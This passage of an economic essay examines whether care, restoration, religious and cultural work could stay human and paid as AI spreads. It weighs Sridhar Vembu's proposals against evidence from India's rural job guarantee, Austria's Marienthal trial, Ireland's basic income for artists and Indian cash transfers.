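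A job can still be done by humans but employ fewer of them. In the same survey, 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to help human workers. If software takes over the notes and night-time monitoring in a care home, so that each carer can look after six residents instead of four, the home needs a third fewer carers. Few of the respondents would object, since the home has not replaced any carer with a robot.

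Some people who object to AI on moral grounds also use it less. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues, who found that people who object morally to AI in one field, such as art, tend to object to it in others, such as legal tools or romantic companions. People whose moral objection was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less, even where it would have benefited them.

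In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together accounted for 91.4% of the differences in how acceptable the uses were. Engineers can reduce risk, and legislators can make a company accountable for its machines, but a robot priest may go on seeming unnatural. Eriksson and colleagues' result is compatible with that of de Mello and colleagues, who compared people rather than uses, but it gives more reason to expect that some objections will fade.

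In May, researchers in Cologne and at the Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics registered a trial called *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which may provide more evidence.

### What the preference costs

Economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that AI could do but that society still gives to people. These jobs are safe only while somebody will pay the extra cost of a human, although a podcast episode is titled *Why Nostalgic Jobs are Safe Jobs*.

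Suppose a family would pay up to 50 rupees an hour more for a human childminder than for an equally capable machine. She charges 60. If the machine costs 40, she costs 20 more, and they hire her. If the machine's price falls to 5, she costs 55 more, and they switch to the machine, even though their preference for a human hasn't changed. She could keep the work by charging 55, but she would earn less.

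The extra cost of hiring her can't exceed her whole wage of 60, because a machine can't cost less than nothing. A family that values having a human rather than a machine at 60 or more will therefore keep her however cheap the machines get. Families who own shares in AI companies might well do so. A family whose only earner has just lost a software job may find the robot repugnant but be unable to afford her. They would probably look after the child themselves, so a human would still do the work, but nobody would be paid for it.

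A government can protect a nostalgic job by banning machines from doing it, as it might for judges. The ban removes the cheaper alternative, but someone still has to pay the judge. *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026), by SHRM, the American association of human-resources managers, finds that 60.4% of US employment has at least one nontechnical barrier to automation. Where customer preference is the only barrier, it will last as long as customers are willing to pay for human work.

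### Farm robots, care robots, AI music and devotional chatbots

Farming is the hardest case for Vembu, because people who buy rice rarely know or care who ploughed the field. India's tiny plots didn't keep out the tractor, so they may not keep out other expensive machines. The *State of Indian Farmer Survey 2013*, by the Delhi research institute Lokniti-CSDS, found that 67% of its 5,350 respondents usually ploughed with a tractor for at least some of the work, though only 7% of households owned one. Most of those who used tractors must have hired or borrowed them, and they could do the same with robots that weed or spray.

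AI crop advice would displace relatively few people. In an old survey, only 15% of farmers got information or help from agriculture department officers. For pesticide advice, 36% went to shopkeepers, who have a reason to sell them more. A chatbot with local soil data would mostly compete with shopkeepers or reach farmers who get no advice. Many more farmers are online now than when the survey was done, so they could adopt chatbots quickly.

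People will keep irregular physical jobs for longer, such as repairing an earth bank on a slope or planting saplings among rocks, because machines are still clumsy or expensive there. Unlike a customer's preference for a human, this protection ends when the machines improve. Soil and water restoration also lacks a single customer to insist on a human or pay one, because the benefit goes to a whole district.

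The case is stronger for nurturing work, though not for all of it. Machines can already remind a patient to take her pills, notice a fall and write up the day's notes. Washing a frail man or calming a frightened child is much harder to automate, and these are also the tasks people most want a human to do.

It is less certain that people will still want humans to provide company. Care homes have used Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to stroking, for many years, and companion chatbots will talk at any hour for very little money. Americans in the Harvard survey rejected AI therapists, but they were thinking of a machine in place of a person, whereas a lonely widow at midnight is usually choosing between a machine and nobody. Companion chatbots can spread this way without anyone deciding to replace a carer, and some families may then visit less or cut a carer's hours.

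People also don't always buy what they say they value. Business Today quoted a reader who replied to Vembu's August post on profit by complaining that technology companies sell addiction and that "we just love to buy addictions".

Whether people will still want human musicians depends on what they are paying for. A shop that wants cheerful background music, or a firm that needs thirty seconds for an advertisement, has little reason to hire a composer when programs such as Suno can turn a line of text into a finished song with vocals. But a village that asks a neighbour's daughter to sing at its festival is paying for her performance. Live music should therefore last better than recorded music, but many musicians need the income from both, and those who lose studio work may be unable to afford to keep giving concerts. Sport is safer because a match is a contest between people, and a machine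 that plays better would spoil it.

Religion had the highest repugnance score, yet Indians have used machines in worship for years. Many temples use an electric device that beats the drum and rings the bells during evening prayers. In 2023 developers released chatbots that answer personal questions with advice based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. The same year, a temple in Kerala accepted a life-size robotic elephant from an animal-welfare group so that it would not need a live one, a case where the moral objection was to using the animal rather than the machine.

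The drummer and the person who explains a verse are therefore already exposed to automation. The priest who consecrates an image or conducts a funeral is much less exposed, because many believers consider the rite valid only if a qualified person performs it, however good the machine becomes. Vembu seems to have something similar in mind for all four headings. In August he described food, teaching and entertainment as each joined with "spirit", and scripture as spirit alone. But believing that only a priest can perform the rite doesn't bring worshippers to the empty temple, and it supports only as many priests as worshippers will pay for.

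### Whether people want these jobs

Jobs that customers want humans to do also need people willing to do them, and Vembu thinks many people want such work. ThePrint's *Sridhar Vembu says farmers, teachers, doctors, priests shouldn’t be ‘profit-driven’* (2026) reports two of his posts on X. On 30 August he asked, "Do we want our farmers, teachers, doctors and priests to be profit-driven?" The next day he wrote that people who had chosen farming would say they loved it and would never mention money. He added that nobody becomes a teacher because the money is good, and that such behaviour would be irrational under economic models.

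Ajay Mallareddy, co-founder of the Centre for Liberty in Hyderabad, pointed to Zoho's own profits in his rebuttal in ThePrint. He also argued that economists accept that people care about vocation, family or charity as well as money. A doctor can be devoted to her patients and want to be well paid. He cited two surveys of farmers. In 2003, 40% said they would take up another career if they had the choice. A decade later, 72% said they liked farming, but 61% said they would leave it for a better-paying job in a city.

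The later figures come from the Lokniti-CSDS survey and are nearly right. Respondents were asked whether they would leave farming if they got a job in a city, with no mention of better pay. Of all respondents, 28.5% said "absolutely", 33.1% said yes if the job was good, and 25.9% said no. Some press accounts are less accurate. Down To Earth's *India's deepening farm crisis* gives the 61% as a share of the 76% who would prefer other work, which would be only 46% of all farmers.

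The same survey asked those who liked farming for their main reason. By far the most common answer, given by 2,248 people, was that it was their traditional occupation. Another 363 said they enjoyed it and 360 said the income was good, so they cited money about as often as enjoyment. If Vembu was speaking only of people who chose to farm, his description fits few farmers, since 81% of respondents called farming their family's ancestral occupation and only 9% had taken it up in recent years.

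They were even less keen on farming for their children. 18% wanted their children to farm, 36% did not, and another 36% would leave the choice to the child. Opposition was stronger in a later Gaon Connection survey, *48% farmers don't want the next generation to take up farming*. Some of this reluctance has little to do with farm work. Among the Lokniti-CSDS respondents who wanted their children to settle in a city, the most common reason was education, ahead of employment, and a good village school might change some of their minds.

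Neither of Mallareddy's surveys provides much evidence about the poorest farm workers. *To farm or not to farm?* (Agarwal and Agrawal, 2016) explains that the 2003 survey covered 51,770 rural households but left out landless labourers who did not lease any land. In the Lokniti-CSDS survey, only 8% of respondents described themselves as farm labourers. Yet restoring soil and water would mostly be labourers' work, done with a spade for a daily wage.

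Farmers' prospects may also have improved since. In early 2024, 76% of the 1,031 Indian farmers surveyed for McKinsey's *Indian farmers optimism is driving interest in new products* expected higher profits over the next two years, up from 37% in 2022. They also complained of a shortage of workers, which suggests that labourers were taking better work when they could find it.

Mallareddy's sharpest point is that Vembu can farm between calls to his software company and walk away whenever he likes, while the villagers who work on his land can't. Villagers estimate that he owns more than 400 acres, where many of them work. This doesn't prove that farm work is bad, but we can learn very little from Vembu's pleasure in village life about how a labourer feels, or how a dismissed programmer would feel if restoring ponds were the only work left.

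Vembu's case is stronger than the exchange suggests, because he also wrote that "farmers reluctantly abandon farming when they can no longer afford it". That fits a survey in which most people like farming but most would leave it. Suppose a city job would bring a farmer 15,000 rupees a month after rent, and he would give up 3,000 of that to stay on his land. He stays as long as the farm earns him at least 12,000. If its income drops to 8,000, he leaves, though he may like farming as much as before.

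Mallareddy accepts this too, and says the same of restaurateurs and novelists. They disagree over what to do about the missing 4,000. Vembu wants profitable companies to support people like this farmer. Mallareddy wants the farm to produce more, or the farmer to have better work to move to. Farming employs 46.1% of India's workers and produces about a fifth of national income, so a farm worker produces roughly 30% as much as a worker elsewhere. Mallareddy imagines 20 people with machinery growing the food that once took 100. The other 80 can build houses, treat patients or "write software", provided the economy creates the jobs.

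That proviso matters much more if Vembu is right about AI. Every country Mallareddy gives as a model, from South Korea to the United States, moved its farmers into factories and offices that needed people. If India's factories and offices can't employ them, raising farm productivity could leave many of the 80 without other work to move into. Agarwal and Agrawal observe that vast numbers of people already stay in farming because they have no alternative. AI could add to their number. Vembu's jobs in nature would then be easy to fill, but mostly with people who had no other choice.

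Korinek and Juelfs take nearly the opposite view in *Preparing for the Nonexistent Future of Work*. They conclude that as the returns to machines rise and labour loses value, society should phase work out, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs, since they gain most from leisure. A labourer who has dug other people's fields for thirty years because he had to would be among the first to stop, while the musician who plays to small audiences out of love might be among the last. Under Vembu's plan the labourer might be digging ponds instead, and whether he minded would probably depend on the pay.

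## How care, restoration and culture could become paid jobs

Vembu has explained where a pond-digger's pay might come from. His case for premise 3, that such work can provide a living, is in a long post of 4 August 2026 that Business Today reported. It has four steps:

1. A region invests in research until it has deep tech, his term for technological capability that others find hard to copy.
2. Other places need that technology, so the region can trade it for imports on good terms.
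3. The proceeds give the region the option of paying its teachers, nurses, farmers, artists, priests and counsellors well.
4. Politics decides whether the region uses that option.

He calls this "Rural Development through Research and Development" and illustrates it with schoolteachers. He wrote that a Swiss teacher earns the price of an iPhone in two to four days, while an Indian teacher needs two to four months. He attributes the gap partly to Switzerland's technology and adds that "the Swiss political economy chooses to pay teachers well". Factories in his own state of Tamil Nadu assemble iPhones, but assembly adds only a small part of the phone's value, which supports his argument.

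Vembu also goes too far when he says that a region without deep tech has to keep going into debt to the outside world. A region that sells rice, shirts or beach holidays can pay for phones, though it can afford fewer of them. Poor terms of trade make a region poorer, but it goes into debt only if it keeps buying more than it sells and somebody lends it the money.

### Why a Swiss teacher earns more

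A Swiss teacher doesn't teach thirty times as many children as an Indian one. In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol explained how pay can rise in a job whose productivity hardly changes. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in Mozart's day, while factories make far more per worker. As factory wages rise, musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will find other work.

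Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson applied similar reasoning to whole countries in 1964. Phones and medicines sell for roughly the same price everywhere, so exporters that produce a lot per worker can pay high wages. Schools and barbershops in the same country hire from the same population, so they have to offer comparable wages.

Suppose an export worker produces goods worth 400 a day in one country and 20 in another. A school in the richer country would get no applicants if it offered 20 a day, so it offers close to 400. A teacher there has thirty pupils, the same as a teacher in the poorer country, but can buy about twenty times as many phones. Her haircuts also cost far more, because the barber's pay has risen too. The iPhone comparison therefore exaggerates the gap in living standards, though the gap is still large.

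This theory supports Vembu's link between technology and teachers' pay, but it leaves less room for political choice than he suggests. Swiss voters and officials set teachers' salaries, but if they set them at Indian levels, the schools would soon have no teachers.

Rising wages also make public services more expensive. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), machines do a larger share of the tasks in private firms than in public services, so services become relatively more expensive when machines get cheaper compared with workers. Suppose machines do 60% of the tasks in firms and 20% in schools, and a machine's cost per task falls from half of a worker's to a tenth. A year of schooling then costs nearly twice as many private goods as before. The country can afford this because it produces more, but the government has to raise the taxes to pay for it.

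### If the productive sector hires almost nobody

Baumol's mechanism raises pay for teachers because they could leave for better-paid jobs, but a deep-tech sector that runs on AI may not offer such jobs.

In a hypothetical district with 10,000 working adults, a deep-tech firm employs 3,000 people at 100,000 rupees a month each, and schools and clinics have to compete with that pay. If the firm then automates and keeps 100 staff, it saves 290 million rupees a month, and the other 9,900 adults lose the employer that was pushing up their wages.

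Their income depends on where the money goes. If the owners spent all of it on local teachers, musicians and carers, each of the 9,900 would receive about 29,000 rupees a month. A 30% tax would provide about 8,800 rupees each. If the owners live elsewhere and the district can't tax them, it gets nothing. Before automation, competition for workers spread much of the income without anyone having to vote for it, but afterwards spreading it depends almost entirely on the fourth step of Vembu's argument.

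The change may be gradual. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition under which more AI raises wages even while labour's share of income falls. The condition depends on σ, which measures how easily AI can replace workers. Labour's share falls when σ is above 1, but wages still rise if σ is below 1/α, where α is the share of income earned by other kinds of capital. If α is a third, that limit is 3. Autor and Kausik estimate that further automation would currently raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. Vembu's mechanism could therefore work for years before it fails, but he offers it as an answer to a future in which most intellectual jobs have gone.

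Oil exporters already have a very productive industry that employs few people. Norway pays its nurses well, while many people in Equatorial Guinea have remained poor despite decades of oil exports. Norway also has many other productive employers, so its nurses' pay isn't due to politics alone. Still, the contrast supports Vembu's warning that a region can have the money without sharing it.

The thesis is also hard to reconcile with his attack on monopoly. Deep tech earns a lot because competitors can't easily copy it, so the surplus meant to pay the teacher is partly the kind of extra income he wants governments to stop AI companies from earning. A country could enforce competition at home and charge foreigners whatever they will pay. But if every country did this, each would pay high prices for the others' technology, and regions with no deep tech of their own would pay the most.

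Location matters too. According to Open Magazine's *Are India’s Biggest Cities Hoarding the Best Jobs?*, Vembu wants research and advanced manufacturing to move out of the big cities so that young people don't have to move to them. A laboratory in Tenkasi would bring its researchers' spending to Tenkasi, but it would do little for a district in Bihar unless the national government moved some of the money there.

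### Who would pay

Money can reach care, restoration and culture in several ways:

| Source | Who provides the money | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | People who want the service | Work that customers will pay for |
| Public wages | Taxpayers | Fill a post the state has created |
| Patronage | Companies and donors | Keep the patron's goodwill |
| Job guarantee | Taxpayers | Do the work on offer |
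| UBI | Taxpayers or a public fund | Nothing |

The money for these jobs has to come from customers, taxes or donations. Restoration has hardly any customers, so it would depend mostly on taxes or donations. Customers also need an income of their own. If most of a musician's audience lives on a UBI, her ticket sales depend on taxes too.

Vembu has practised patronage himself. In June 2026 he offered to support Dhandapani Subramaniam, a struggling priest who serves four temples in a Tamil village and lives with his widowed 78-year-old sister, according to Business Today's *'Prosperity alone won't make us happy'* (2026). The offer is generous, but it depended on a rich man hearing about one priest, and nobody is obliged to help a priest in the next village.

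So most of Vembu's alternative would rely on redistribution, as a UBI does. A woman who digs ponds on a public wage and a neighbour who receives a UBI both live on money that the state has collected from someone else, but she has to work for hers and the village gets a pond. Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful the pond is, how the state treats her, and what happens to people who can't do such work.

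### India's rural job guarantee

India has run the largest test of paying people to restore soil and water. Under a 2005 law, any rural household whose adults volunteered for unskilled manual work could claim at least 100 days of it a year. Much of the work was digging ponds and canals or building village roads.

Parliament replaced that law in December 2025, and the new one came into force on 1 July 2026. Its name is the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, or VB-G RAM G. PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* sets out the main changes:

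| | 2005 law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed days per household | 100 | 125 |
| Who pays the wages | Central government | Central government 60%, state 40% in most states |
| Spending above the central allocation | No fixed allocation for each state | The state pays all of it |
| Peak farming season | No required pause | Up to 60 days without work |

The law's four categories of work are water security, rural infrastructure, livelihoods and protection against extreme weather. Water security work is close to what Vembu means by nature, though it pays far less than he has in mind. IANS's *VB-G RAM G Act* (2026) gives a minimum wage of 300 rupees a day and a national average of 327.4. At the average wage, a household that worked all 125 days would earn about 41,000 rupees a year, or 3,400 a month.

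Few households are likely to get that much. By 24 September the scheme had provided about 317 million days of work and had 109 million active workers, according to a government factsheet reported in Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). That averages under three days each in the scheme's first twelve weeks, though many of them may not have asked for work. On the eve of the launch, the rural development minister had said the priority was that "no eligible rural worker remains without work even for a single day", according to The Pioneer's *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force* (2026). The average wage was 283 rupees, below the announced minimum, perhaps because such schemes often pay by the amount of earth a worker moves.

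Official figures also showed significantly fewer workdays than a year earlier in what is usually the busiest season, according to Hindustan Times' *Employment generation slowed under VB-G Ram G* (2026). IMPRI's *VB-G RAM G and Rural Employment* reports that the old scheme had already been shrinking, from 3.9 billion workdays in the pandemic year of 2020–21 to about 1.8 billion in the last nine months of 2025. The government attributed that decline partly to better conditions in the villages.

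People may need less of this work, but that can't be the whole explanation, because officials have long turned applicants away. In a review of research on the old scheme, Sukhtankar calls the word "guarantee" a misnomer because the state rations the work. The new funding rule gives states more reason to ration it, because a state that has used up its central allocation has to pay a labourer's entire wage, whereas under the old law it paid none of it.

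### What the guarantee did to private wages

The best evidence on the old scheme comes from a trial in Andhra Pradesh. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2017) studied a reform that gave workers biometric payment cards so that their wages arrived more reliably. The government randomly chose which sub-districts got the cards first. The trial compares a well-run guarantee with a badly run one, so it can't show what would happen without any guarantee.

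Better administration alone raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and cut poverty by 26%. The scheme itself provided 14% of the extra income, and the other 86% came mostly from private employers paying more and hiring more. Wages rose by 10% in the months when the scheme was most active, according to Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings*.

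Higher wages normally lead farmers to hire fewer people, but they need not when a few landowners provide all the jobs in a village. Three such landowners can hold pay at 200 rupees even when a labourer's work is worth 300 to them. If she can earn 250 on a public works site, they have to match it, and she is still worth hiring. Consistent with this, Muralidharan and colleagues found larger employment gains where fewer people owned the land. They also found lower returns to landowners, so labourers gained partly at the landowners' expense.

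The new law weakens this effect by pausing the scheme in the season when farmers most need labourers and labourers could bargain hardest. The government's own account, PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), lists "prevention of wage inflation" among the benefits of the pause. If Vembu wants farm and restoration work to pay decently, he should oppose it.

A UBI would also help the labourer refuse 200 rupees. The trial is strong evidence for giving poor workers an alternative, but it can't show whether the alternative should be a job or a payment.

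### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Austria tried a much smaller and more generous job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident out of work for at least nine months. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) paired similar participants among the first 62 and drew lots to decide which of each pair would start four months earlier. They also compared the town with similar ones nearby.

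Participants trained for about eight weeks. The service then subsidised a job with an ordinary employer or, if they couldn't find one, employed them in a new social enterprise. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month for full-time work. Of the 112 people who were eligible at some point, 80 found a job, including 45 at the enterprise.

The enterprise's jobs were a little like those on Vembu's list. It employed thirteen carpenters, seven tailors and six gardeners, and participants planted a vegetable garden where anyone could pick food for free. A 60-year-old man who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years archived Marienthal's history with the local museum.

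Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns. Most of the extra days were in subsidised jobs. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the new jobs had displaced existing ones. Participants also felt more useful and more secure, though the surveys covered only about twenty people in each group.

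The state spent an average of €1,092 a month on each person in the guarantee, little more than the €850 it spent on each unemployed person in the other towns. The difference was small because participants no longer drew most of their benefits. This is the most encouraging result for Vembu, but it depends on Austria's welfare system. Most Indian labourers get no unemployment benefit, so an Indian guarantee would save little by replacing it.

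Scale is also a problem, because a few dozen people can renovate furniture without putting a local carpenter out of business, but several thousand probably couldn't. Participants were also about 45 on average and had been out of work for years, so most private employers weren't looking for them. Dismissed programmers would be a different group, and many would expect more than the minimum wage.

### Care workers on an honorarium

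India already employs many women in what Vembu calls nurture. About a million accredited social health activists, known as ASHAs, visit homes, accompany pregnant women to hospital and help with vaccination. More than a million Anganwadi workers, supported by helpers, run village centres that feed and teach small children.

The state treats both groups as honorary workers rather than regular employees. In 2018 the central government set the Anganwadi worker's honorarium at 4,500 rupees a month and the helper's at 2,250. ASHAs get small fees for particular tasks and a monthly payment for routine duties, which the health ministry raised from 2,000 rupees to 3,500 in 2025. Many states add their own money. A labourer on the rural scheme's minimum wage would earn the Anganwadi worker's central honorarium in fifteen days. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that Anganwadi staff were entitled to gratuity,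 a lump sum on leaving a job, but the ruling did not make them regular government employees.

These jobs show that a government can create care work on a huge scale without paying enough to live on. The women have few other employers to turn to, and the state can justify paying them less by calling them volunteers. Vembu's praise of people who don't do their work for the money could also be used to justify low pay, though he wants them to earn more.

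Their pay also raises doubts about his claim that a region needs deep tech before it can pay such workers decently. An extra 10,000 rupees a month for a million ASHAs would cost 120 billion rupees a year, about 8% of the 1.5 trillion that the government expects the new rural job scheme to need. India couldn't pay all its carers Swiss wages, but it could pay these women considerably more now.

### Ireland's payment to artists

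Ireland chose something closer to a UBI for culture. From 2022 its government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, selected by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Recipients had to show that they were practising artists, but they did not have to produce a set amount of work.

According to a cost-benefit study by the consultancy Alma Economics for the Irish government, recipients' monthly income from art rose by more than €500, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They seem to have used the money to do more of the work they had trained for. Recipients in the American trial mainly took more leisure instead, though Ireland had selected people who already had a vocation.

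The study estimated benefits of €1.39 for every euro of net public cost. Nearly €80 million of the roughly €100 million in benefits was a money value placed on the artists' wellbeing. Without it, the return falls to about 30 cents per euro. A government may reasonably count its citizens' wellbeing as a benefit, but then it should also count it when assessing a UBI.

In 2026 the government replaced the pilot with a permanent scheme. It again offers 2,000 places at €325 a week for three years, after which recipients are excluded from the next round. The payment can therefore support an artist through a project such as an album, but it doesn't last long enough to plan a career around. Most eligible artists receive no support from the scheme, and neither do former programmers who want to become artists.

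### What it takes to make people work for the money

Requiring people to work is worthwhile only if the work is useful. Prokerala's *VB-G RAM G guarantees 125 days of rural employment* (2026) reports that Rajasthan's chief minister blamed the old Indian scheme for temporary roads, unfinished water structures and fake job cards. He had a political motive, since his party replaced the scheme, but PIB also reports that inspectors found missing works and machines doing jobs meant for people. Sukhtankar considers the scheme's overall effect on rural productivity to be unknown.

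Public works can still be useful. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (2021) found that a programme for poor residents of Addis Ababa improved their neighbourhoods, and estimated that it would raise private wages across the city by 18.6% once it covered every area. J-PAL's *Public works programs and labor market outcomes* (2024) concludes that such schemes in poorer countries raise earnings while they last but usually don't improve people's job prospects years later. That would be a serious problem for a government that treated restoration jobs as a stepping stone to other employment, but it matters less for Vembu, who wants them to be permanent.

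Supervision also costs money. The new Indian law allows up to 9% of spending to go to administration, up from 6%, and the government argues that the old scheme had too few staff. Austria provided trainers, social workers and doctors for a few dozen people. Administrators of a UBI would also have to identify recipients and send the money, but they would not have to measure anyone's work.

Those measurements give officials power, because they decide whose application to accept, record who turned up and certify the work before the wage is paid. *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* (Nitnaware) reports a coalition of workers' groups' allegations that officials were holding back work, wages remained unpaid and facial-recognition attendance was shutting people out. The Andhra Pradesh trial shows that biometric technology can also get wages to workers more reliably, so the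 fault may lie in how officials use it. The new law requires payment within a fortnight of the work, but the old scheme had deadlines too. A late wage is harder on a labourer than a late UBI payment, because she has spent the day digging and can't use it to earn money elsewhere.

Courts offer some protection when labourers have a legal right to work, because they can sue over it. They couldn't do that if their jobs depended on a company's goodwill, though few can afford a lawyer over a week's pay. In August 2026 the Supreme Court closed a case about wages under the old scheme and left the petitioner free to challenge the new law (Jain, 2026, *'MNREGA Did Wonderful Job,' Says Supreme Court Disposing Plea On Wages*). The chief justice remarked that the old scheme was not a "freebie", the word Vembu uses for election handouts.

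The work requirement is hardest to defend for people who can't work. Austria offered shorter hours or lighter tasks to those with health problems, and anyone who turned down a job kept their unemployment benefit. India's scheme offers unskilled manual labour, which someone with a bad back can't do. Any country that chose a job guarantee over a UBI would still need a cash transfer for people who can't work, and officials to decide who qualified.

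The state would also have to decide how to treat a daughter who looks after her father. She can't leave him to dig a pond, although she works longer hours than most of the people digging ponds. The state could pay her as his carer, which would fit Vembu's idea of nurture well. It would then have to send someone into her home to check that she was doing the job, or pay her without checking.

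## Basic income and cash transfers in India

Many Indian states already send money to women without checking how they spend their days. Some supporters defend the payments as a return for women's unpaid work, according to ThePrint's *More states giving out cash transfers. They aren't substitutes for investments* (2026). In a post on 2 August 2026, which Free Press Journal covered, Vembu said that India already had elements of a UBI in its "freebies", by which he probably meant such payments.

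### What the "freebies" are

Indians use the word for almost anything a government gives away, including free electricity and loan waivers. Three kinds of help come closest to a basic income:

| Programme | Who gets it | What they get | Cost per year (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free grain | About 800 million people | Usually 5 kg a month each | 2.27 trillion |
| State payments to women | Women who meet their state's rules | 1,000 rupees a month in Tamil Nadu, 3,000 in West Bengal | 1.7 trillion |
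| PM-KISAN | About 94 million farmers | 2,000 rupees three times a year | 0.64 trillion |

The grain and farm costs are from the central budget for 2026–27, which *Union Budget 2026-27* (Raj, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reviews for the Reserve Bank of India. The cost of the payments to women is the finance ministry's estimate for 2025–26. PIB's *23rd Instalment of PM-KISAN* (2026) reports that the government sent 188.8 billion rupees to 94.4 million farmers on 20 June, including 21.8 million women. PM India, the prime minister's website, gives a slightly higher count of 94.9 million farmers, perhaps because some payments went through late.

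Neither India's free grain programme nor PM-KISAN is a UBI. Free grain reaches more than half the population and costs the government about 240 rupees a month per person, but it doesn't give families cash for other needs, such as rent. PM-KISAN pays cash, worth 500 rupees a month, but only to families that own farmland, which excludes landless farm labourers.

The payments to women are the most similar in form to a UBI, because they are regular, paid in cash and don't require work. But they exclude men and many women. Khar (2026) reports in *From NYAY to AI* that Tamil Nadu pays over 13 million women who head households and fall below its income and asset limits. Bihar's best-known scheme is even less like a UBI, since it gave eligible women 10,000 rupees to start a business.

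Vembu's word "elements" is therefore fair. The three programmes together cost about 4.6 trillion rupees a year, or 1.3% of India's gross domestic product (GDP), which MoSPI's *National Accounts Statistics* (2026) puts at 345.4 trillion rupees for 2025–26.

Small payments can still matter to people who earn little. ThePrint cites an estimate by the academic Chandrika Singh that cash transfers make up 11% to 24% of the monthly income of women who do casual labour in seven states, and 11% to 87% for self-employed women. Singh's work also puts transfers at 40% to 50% of monthly consumption per person for at least half of rural people. Down To Earth's *Economic Survey 2026* restates this as the share of household consumption that the transfers pay for, which would require far larger transfers. If each person in a family of five consumes 3,000 rupees' worth a month, a payment of 1,500 to the mother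 is half of one person's consumption but only a tenth of the family's.

Vembu also seems right that political pressure for more handouts will grow. The number of states making such payments to women rose more than fivefold in three years. Sayantan Kundu and Amarendu Nandy, in Business Standard's *Cash transfer schemes need cost justification and impact evaluation* (2026), link nine of the schemes to elections. They explain that the schemes appeal to politicians because a bank transfer arrives regularly and the recipient knows whom to thank, while the benefits of a better school come slowly and nobody in particular gets the credit. In West Bengal, a new government doubled the standard payment to 3,000 rupees, and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *India's freebie economy*, doubts that any successor will dare to cut it.

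But this pressure doesn't necessarily lead to a UBI. Parties court women because women vote as a group and a scheme can target them. A party with a fixed sum to spend may win more votes by paying 3,000 rupees to some people than by paying 500 to everyone.

### From a village pilot to an election pledge

India has tried something much closer to a UBI on a small scale. Between 2011 and 2013, the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a trade union, ran two pilots in the central state of Madhya Pradesh with money from UNICEF. In the larger one, every resident of eight villages received a monthly payment, and researchers compared them with people in twelve similar villages. The payment was 200 rupees for each adult and 100 for each child, with the child's share going to the mother. After a year the amounts rose to 300 and 150. The smaller pilot paid these higher amounts for a year in one tribal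 village and used another for comparison. About 6,000 people took part in all.

A couple with three children therefore received 700 rupees a month at first and 1,050 later, which helped with food and seed but was not enough to live on. Guy Standing, a British economist who helped design the pilots, and his colleagues reported that more children reached a normal weight for their age, with the clearest gains among girls. Families bought more vegetables and pulses. Adults worked more overall, and many moved from casual labour on other people's land to their own fields or small businesses, much as recipients later did in Kenya.

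These results count against the idea that cash makes poor villagers idle, but the pilots involved only twenty villages, and some of the people who ran them and wrote them up were campaigning for a basic income. The villagers also kept their subsidised food, so the pilots didn't test how replacing it with cash would affect children's weight.

A few years later, the finance ministry's chief economic adviser, Arvind Subramanian, devoted a chapter to UBI in the 2016–17 Economic Survey, the ministry's annual review of the economy. He worked out a payment of 7,620 rupees a year, or 635 a month, meant to lift nearly everyone above the poverty line. It would cost 4.9% of GDP if the richest quarter of the population did not take it. Leaving them out makes his proposal a very broad cash transfer rather than a true UBI. Subramanian hoped to pay for it by closing existing schemes, many of which lost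 money to waste or to people who weren't poor. He thought India should discuss the idea seriously but not introduce it yet.

In the 2019 general election, Rahul Gandhi's Congress party pledged 72,000 rupees a year to each family in the poorest fifth. It called the scheme NYAY, an acronym of the Hindi for "minimum income scheme" and also a word for "justice". Paying about 50 million families would have cost 3.6 trillion rupees a year. PM-KISAN, which Narendra Modi's government had launched just before the election, paid each farming family 6,000 rupees a year, a twelfth of what NYAY promised. Congress lost heavily. NYAY would also have been difficult to run, because officials would have had to decide which families were in the poorest fifth, and a family just above the line would have got nothing.

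### Why the idea came back, and who wants it

AI revived discussion of basic income in India in 2026. Labroo reports in *Could AI usher in the advent of Universal Basic Income for India?* that the five largest Indian IT companies hired only 17 people in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, down from 17,764 the year before. These must be net figures, since firms of that size replace thousands of leavers each year, but they would still mean far fewer openings for new graduates. Khar links the lack of jobs to protests by the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement against unemployment.

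Khar and Labroo both want a UBI, but Khar would merge existing subsidies and state payments into a single scheme, while Labroo would also cut inefficient subsidies but add a high wealth tax, since the owners of AI stand to gain most. Khosla (2018) described a similar split among UBI supporters in *Politics Can Distort the Intent and Value of a Universal Basic Income*. Some want UBI to shrink a meddling welfare state, and others want it alongside better public services.

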